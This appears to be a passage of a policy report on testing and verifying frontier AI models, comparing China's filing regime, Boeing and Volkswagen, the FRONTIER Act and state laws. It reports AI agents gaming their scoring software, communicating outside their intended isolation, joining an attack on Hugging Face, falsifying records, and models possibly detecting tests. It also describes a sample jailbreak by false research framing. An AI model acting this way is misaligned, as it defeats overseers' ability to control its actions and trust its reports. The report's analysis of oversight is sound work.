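The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. The provider must update all the banks at least once a month.

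Suppose a company has a bank of 2,000 questions. Its staff draw 1,000 at random, put them to the chatbot and read the answers. The chatbot passes this part of the assessment if at least 90% of the answers are acceptable, which allows up to 100 unacceptable ones. Luck is a minor factor with a sample this large. A chatbot that would answer 12% of the bank unacceptably would pass less than 1% of the time.

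The pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined, though. If the bank has 50 questions on a particular risk, about 25 of them will appear in the sample. A chatbot could fail every question on three such risks, about 75 in total, and still be allowed about 25 more failures. That may be tolerable when the failures are rude remarks about people from certain provinces, but it would be a poor rule for dangers where a single failure could be catastrophic. A regulator of frontier models would need a separate limit for each of those dangers.

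The companies being regulated also have a lot of influence over the test. The standard fixes the number and subjects of the questions, but the provider writes them. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard. They know the technology, but they also have an interest in a test they can pass. The tests in the draft didn't require anyone to try to trick the model. Bit Wise gives a hypothetical example of a chatbot that refuses a question about the Tiananmen Square protests, then answers it when the user claims to be researching foreign misinformation.

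### What the Chinese authorities re-test

A company that passes its own test must still apply to the government before it can launch. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the next steps. The company sends the provincial internet regulator its safety assessment, test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. It also supplies test accounts, some with its additional content filters and some without. Provincial officials review the documents and run their own safety tests. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national regulator, which reviews the documents and the technology again before issuing a filing number. A company that fails at the provincial stage can revise its documents or adjust the model and resubmit.

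The two kinds of account let officials see whether an acceptable answer comes from the model itself or from a filter around it. UK AISI asks for versions of a model with and without safeguards for a similar reason.

Less is known about what officials ask the model. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found no official account of the tests, though everyone expected political content to come first. Some lawyers said the regulator had outsourced the testing. Sources also disagreed on whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents, and the practice may have varied by province.

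A Financial Times report from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, describes officials conducting the review in the conference room of a company in Hangzhou. The company failed the first time. An employee said "the reason wasn't very clear", so the staff asked people at other companies and guessed what to change. The process took months, and the company passed on its second attempt. According to NBC Chicago, which drew on the same reporting, the reviews also cover training data and safety processes.

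Officials may demand more than the written minimum. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, which helps other companies comply, advised preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and showing a refusal rate of at least 97%. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* put the number of questions at 20,000 to 70,000. Both figures predate the current standard, and the gap between them suggests that companies' experiences differed.

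The law calls this procedure a filing, but it works much like a licence, since a public service can't properly launch until officials accept the filing. Providers whose products merely connect to a model that has already completed the process register with the local regulator and don't have to submit a safety assessment. By the end of October 2026, 955 products had been registered this way.

The public sees very little of the evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, and only nine had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have shown much more to the authorities, but outsiders can't tell how well the authorities examined it.

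### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but has long delegated much of the work. Under an authorisation from 2009, Boeing employees examined parts of Boeing's own designs and approved them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervised them, but Boeing paid their salaries. Boeing therefore did some of the judging as well as the testing, which brought the arrangement closer to self-certification than supervised developer testing should be.

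The FAA saw a safety assessment of an early, weaker version of MCAS. That version operated only at high speed and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

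Boeing also didn't give the FAA one troubling simulator result. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot considered the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds.

The problem came to light only after the Lion Air crash, which investigators traced to MCAS. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. It grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

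Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to give pilots more control, and the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The next month, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf. The law also makes manufacturers disclose information about safety-critical systems and lets the FAA penalise managers who pressure those employees. But Congress kept delegation because the FAA has never had enough engineers to do all the work itself.

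### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen ran the required tests and reported genuine results. In the United States, carmakers measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory while the car drives on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. They send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. The EPA saw that Volkswagen's diesel cars met the limits in these tests.

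The agency missed software that detected when a car was being tested, using signs such as its speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test in a government laboratory couldn't expose this, because the software detected that test as well.

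The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, discovered the discrepancy while trying to show that diesel cars in America were cleaner than those in Europe. It commissioned West Virginia University to test three cars on the road with portable equipment. Two were Volkswagens, which far exceeded the emissions limits. The third, a BMW, mostly met them.

The results appeared in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, then recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after California and the EPA had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The veto worked as Carpenter and Ezell describe, because Volkswagen needed the regulators' permission for its next products, but the regulators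 could use the veto only after somebody had tested the cars differently.

About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EPA responded by warning carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions and refused to say which ones. The European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine their manufacturers.

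### Tests that developers can't rehearse

Anyone who knows a fixed test in advance can prepare for it, and not all preparation is cheating. In China, a "cottage industry" of agencies coaches AI companies for the government's test, according to Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. If the questions represent the danger well, this coaching could make the chatbots better at avoiding it. But a chatbot that learns only to handle the expected wording will score higher while behaving much the same with real users. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, an AI model may also detect a test without anyone programming it to.

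One reply is to publish the dangers being tested for and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, much as De Mooy proposed for the American hacking benchmark. Secrecy is harder to keep when the developer runs the test, because its staff see each question. Officials can instead put the secret questions to the model themselves, as the Chinese authorities can with their test accounts. They can also demand new questions each time. OpenAI similarly built hacking tasks from newly public flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a regulator could require tasks that became public only after a model's training had ended. New questions for a chatbot take little work to write, but a new simulated network takes experts a lot of work to build.

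*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities have started to build their own safety benchmark, covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. If they use it in the filing process, providers will no longer write all of their own test questions. But too much secrecy can leave a developer guessing why it failed, as happened to the company in Hangzhou. A regulator can avoid this by telling a developer which danger its model failed on, and roughly how badly, without revealing the questions.

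Surprise inspections deal with a different kind of cheating. FDA inspectors visit trial sites and compare patients' records with the data the company submitted. Similarly, an inspector could arrive during an AI developer's test and check that the model being tested is the one the developer plans to release. After release, officials could test the model through an ordinary customer account without identifying themselves. This would be the closest equivalent to measuring a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. The chance of such a check might also deter cheating.

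The regulator can also demand the raw data. European drug regulators used to accept trial summaries when the FDA wanted fuller reports, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe later moved towards the stricter American approach. For an AI model, the raw data would include a full record of the commands it tried, so the regulator could see any behaviour like GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks on security infrastructure. Raw laboratory data wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen, because the measurements were real. Access to Boeing's simulator results could have alerted the FAA, if it had enough engineers to read them.

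None of this helps if the developer changes the product after the regulator has examined it, as Boeing did with MCAS. The Chinese standard requires a new safety assessment after "important" updates, but Bit Wise found little explanation in the draft of which updates counted. AI developers change their models often, and the effects of a small change can be hard to predict. A regulator would have to specify which changes cancel a pass, and require the developer to report any other changes so that officials could order a new test.

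## Licensed outside verifiers do the checking

A regulator with too few engineers to review a developer's test data can license private experts to do it. Supporters hope this will provide checks as independent as a government tester's without making the government compete with AI companies for staff.

### The case for private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an early version of this approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules for AI, while an industry that regulates itself doesn't answer to voters. Under their scheme, the government would set the outcomes and require developers to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that these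 regulators would hold government licences and compete to find the best way to achieve the government's objectives.

The government might decide that no released model may enable an amateur to shut down a hospital by hacking it. Each private regulator would choose its own tests and safeguards to prevent this, and one that found a cheaper or more reliable method would win customers. Officials would supervise a handful of regulators and wouldn't have to build their own simulated network for the tests.

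Officials who license regulators would still have to tell good ones from lax ones. They can compare results when harms are common, as with car accidents. But catastrophes are so rare that a careless regulator could have a spotless record for years, while its low fees and quick approvals attracted developers. Officials therefore have to examine a regulator's methods as well as its results.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that publish safety and security standards and certify developers that meet them. A certified developer would gain protection from civil lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Because joining is voluntary, the scheme works only if developers fear those lawsuits enough to want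 the protection. Victims of misuse would lose one way of getting compensation.

Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, argue for audits because they think publication alone can't establish trust. Many details of a developer's security are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. With private auditors, the public also wouldn't have to rely entirely on the government's technical ability.

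The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would choose their own measures and examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside the company even if it is never sold. Each finding would state the conditions under which it held and would lapse when those conditions changed. To keep the auditors honest, the proposal includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

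Several of the co-authors work for organisations that could expect to carry out such audits, including METR and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know the work well, but they also have an interest in seeing more of it.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a week with a finished model to months inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

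| Level | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
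| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In an audit of GPT-6 Astra at the lowest level, an auditor might measure how well the model hacks but take OpenAI's word that customers will get the same version. At the highest level, the auditor would have to rule out that OpenAI had swapped the model or hidden a worse result. Nobody can yet give that assurance, so licensing today's auditors wouldn't guarantee that they could catch an AI developer cheating as Volkswagen did.

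### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would write licensed verification into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. It has six sponsors, three from each party, and the leading Democrat is Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

The bill sorts developers into tiers. The amounts in this table cover the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier listed above theirs.

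| Tier | Threshold | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, by an auditor that needs no licence |
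| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | An assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

King, who supports the bill, points out that a company must meet both money tests, so a research venture that sold nothing could spend well over $10 billion and never need a licensed verifier. King would require a verifier for any company that meets either test. King also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover some of those models. King suggests letting officials move the threshold in both directions, or adding a test of what the model can do.

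### How verifiers would get a licence and what they would assess

An organisation seeking to become a verifier would apply to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The application would include a plan covering the organisation's tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would follow up on problems and keep pace with new technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. A verifier could subcontract specialised work, such as a hacking test, but would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

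The verifier would then judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The assessment would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

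Risk is "acceptable" under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This standard is hard for a technical expert to apply. If a verifier confirmed that Astra could break into hardened systems, it would have to weigh the chance of a disastrous attack against the benefit to defenders who use the model to find flaws first. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach different conclusions. OpenAI's own blueprint reserved such decisions for democratic governments, but the bill initially gives them to a private organisation. The Under Secretary could limit the verifier's discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

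Under the bill, a developer could release a model without a verifier's prior approval. Reports would be due at least every six months, and a developer could release several models between them. A verifier would have to send a supplementary report within seven days if it decided that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check a finding or follow up on an accident.

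Two years could pass between the law's enactment and the first report, even if the first verifier were licensed on the day the licensing rules came out. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write those rules. A very large developer would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first available one being licensed, and the verifier could take another six months to report.

### Access, choice and payment

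Developers would have to give verifiers prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else they reasonably needed. A developer could impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the verifier would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report. Verifiers would be in a much stronger position than UK AISI, which has to negotiate access with each developer.

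The verifier would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State attorneys general who signed up for the reports could challenge excessive redactions.

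A developer that refused access or failed to publish could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not list ignoring a verifier's recommendations as a violation, so a developer could openly disagree with the verifier and carry on, unless the danger became serious enough for an emergency order.

King notes that each developer would hire a verifier of its choice, and expects competition to reward verifiers that are quick, competent and reasonably priced. Competition could also reward lenient verifiers. The bill has no express clause on who pays the licensed verifier, though presumably the developer would. It allows the developer to pay for the separate yearly audit as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, and forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

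The Under Secretary would have to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and sources of income. These would need to set out how a verifier that depends on fees from AI companies can still demonstrate its independence from the industry. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body.

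### How a verifier could lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence, departed seriously from its approved plan or relied on obsolete methods. The Under Secretary would also have to do so if models the verifier had verified turned out to pose an unacceptable catastrophic risk, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored that recommendation.

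That exception gives verifiers a good reason to report bad news, but also a reason to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations, which could make the serious ones harder to spot.

The threat of revocation matters because there would be few other ways to punish a bad verifier. The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Its fines for breaching the verification rules apply only to developers. But an official might hesitate to revoke a licence if only three or four organisations were qualified to assess frontier models. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers, so Congress would at least know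 about such a shortage.

### The government's emergency power

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

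The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The developer could then demand a hearing, and a decision would be due within 30 days. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for more than a month before a judge reviewed it.

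In return, the FRONTIER Act would protect developers from informal pressure by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration's handling of GPT-5.6 and of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 shows why companies might want such a rule. But an official could still use another law to restrict a model by citing a different or less immediate danger.

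### Checking a developer against its own promises

A common objection to outside audits is that they may show only whether a company kept its own promises. If OpenAI had set its "Critical" level for hacking so high that no model could reach it, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework.

The objection applies to the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. A large developer below the "very large" threshold needs only the yearly audit of whether it has substantially complied with its own framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The requirements would have to address how developers choose their danger thresholds, but the Under Secretary would decide whether to also specify where those thresholds should lie.

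The bill handles this better for the largest developers, whose verifiers must judge whether the framework itself is adequate. A developer that followed a weak framework would fail. King compares the two checks to marking an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound. King considers it efficient to reserve the longer check for the companies that pose the most risk.

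Ball's proposal answers the objection differently, by having the private body rather than the developer write and publish the standard that the developer has to meet. The developer could still look for a certifier with an easy standard, so the government would have to withdraw its authorisation from certifiers that attracted customers this way. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues want would compare a company with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. The comparison with best practices is demanding if at least one company has good ones, but it won't help if every company has overlooked the same danger.

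### From the June draft to December

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The override applied to state laws on how companies develop models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft.

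The July bill would override state law on fewer subjects than the draft, namely disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. But unlike the draft, it has no expiry date. King reports that the changes won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

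The sponsors also removed most of the money. The June draft gave CAISI a role in the verification system and authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI and gives its duties to the new Under Secretary, without authorising any funds for the office. The registration fee for developers could cover only the cost of registration. The Under Secretary would have to judge the technical plans of every would-be verifier, so the office would need many of the experts the government already struggles to hire. King wants Congress to fund CAISI separately, so that it can develop test methods for verifiers and officials to share.

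The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In August, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September. He also wanted new rules on keeping models contained, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two other AI safety proposals, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

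Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the session ends. The next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The sponsors could then reintroduce the bill. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what Congress would do about AI.

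### State schemes and Anthropic's draft

California's legislature passed a licensing plan, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, at the end of August 2026. The bill would require the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 1, 2028, and these organisations could test frontier models before release (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Accounts of what happened to the bill after it passed the legislature conflict, so it is safer not to treat it as a law in force.

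Illinois has also taken up outside verification in SB 315, and Connecticut has done so through a pilot. A Massachusetts Senate provision on it went to a conference committee, where the two chambers negotiate a common text.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, so it would probably block a state law that required developers to undergo audits for catastrophic risk. It might allow a scheme like California's if the scheme only certified verifiers and let developers decide whether to use them.

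Anthropic has circulated a different plan in Congress, a confidential draft bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026. Evaluators would need no licence under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Secretary act first and go before a judge later.

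Without licensing, experienced evaluators could start work as soon as the law took effect, and the government wouldn't need a new office to approve them. But nobody would examine their methods in advance, and officials would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator did poor work. Safety advocates called the leaked draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June proposal for a regulator that could block models that failed its tests. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

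### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In August 2026, METR, an unlicensed outside body, investigated a serious accident at a frontier developer on terms the developer had to agree to. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is about the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

In early July, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The exercises' creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be hacked in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the scoring software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging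 Face.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

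About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The agents falsified these records because they wrongly believed the scoring software would read them. All the falsifications METR found were small experiments, but they matter for anyone planning to audit AI companies because auditors normally treat such records as evidence.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. After METR pointed out gaps in its first set of about 285 transcripts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied many more. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and the messages the agents had exchanged. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly.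 OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so the team could not question it either.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, about which models were involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the exercises contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the dates covered. The inquiry did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies would help. It also left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would want answers to most of these omitted questions. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes in training,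 which could take weeks or months.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

METR also faced a subtler pressure to keep developers willing to cooperate. It acknowledged worrying that it would discourage companies from inviting outsiders to future investigations, and said this had affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its findings, and deserves credit for disclosing the problem. A body with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

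METR took no fee, in line with its policy, but it accepted free credits from OpenAI for the company's models and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. That figure doesn't include the researchers' time. METR spent the credits on AI agents that read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which AI models process text). METR believed the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without this help.

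The agents that read the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no case of deliberate deception but wasn't confident that it would have detected one. Using another developer's model would have reduced this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

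Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control over its models within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Under Secretary could then have ordered an assessment by a licensed verifier, which would have sent its full findings to the government and OpenAI at the same time. OpenAI could have redacted only the public version. But OpenAI would still have chosen the verifier, which might well have wanted OpenAI to hire it again.

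## The developer chooses its own tests and must disclose the results

Government testing, supervised developer testing and licensed verification all need officials who can judge what makes a good test. Supporters of developer testing with disclosure think it is too early for officials to make that judgment. They would let each developer choose its own tests but legally require it to disclose its methods and results, so that regulators, competitors and researchers can learn which tests work.

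Recent hacking tests lend this argument some support. OpenAI and Irregular both know the field well, yet they chose different targets for GPT-6 Astra and reached different conclusions. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a law that had made ExploitBench the official test would now require developers to run a test that can't distinguish between the best models. If five developers each publish a method, a regulator can compare all five before making any of them compulsory. Competitors can copy the best one, and an outside researcher might spot a mistake that all five made.

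### "Trust but verify"

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious AI safety bill, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to put the advice into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

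In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as an answer to what they call an evidence dilemma. A government that regulates AI before it has enough evidence may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check what they say.

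Ziosi and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough by itself. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential reports, and another works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

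SB 53 does much more for trust than for verification. It does not let officials inspect a model, order another test or reject a weak safety framework. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue. Otherwise, verification depends on outsiders reading what developers publish.

### Who has to comply

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

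Descriptions of New York's RAISE Act written in 2025 are mostly out of date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace it with California's text. The compromise copied much of the California law and dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits. Illinois has since enacted a similar law that also requires audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers all three states' laws.

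Both laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the important duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A rich laboratory that sold very little would be exempt from those duties, and from licensed verification under the federal FRONTIER Act. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

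### What developers must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, the protection of model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't set any of the thresholds or specify which tests to use.

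California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than the day of release. A system card can serve as this report. Every frontier developer has to give seven basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

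- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- whatever else it did to follow the framework

"Catastrophic risk" has almost the same meaning as in the FRONTIER Act. The definition covers hacking that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It less clearly covers hacking by a criminal who uses a model and directs each step. A developer might therefore be able to leave some of its most relevant hacking tests out of the report.

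Both laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

### What only the government sees

A "release" under these laws means making a model available to someone outside the company for use, so a developer can run a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it. But large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

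Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Both laws list four kinds:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour

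If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so the public will see only anonymised totals.

New York's amended text, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), closely follows California's, but some of the differences favour the regulator. The penalties in the table come from GovBuddy's copy of SB 53 and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

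| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
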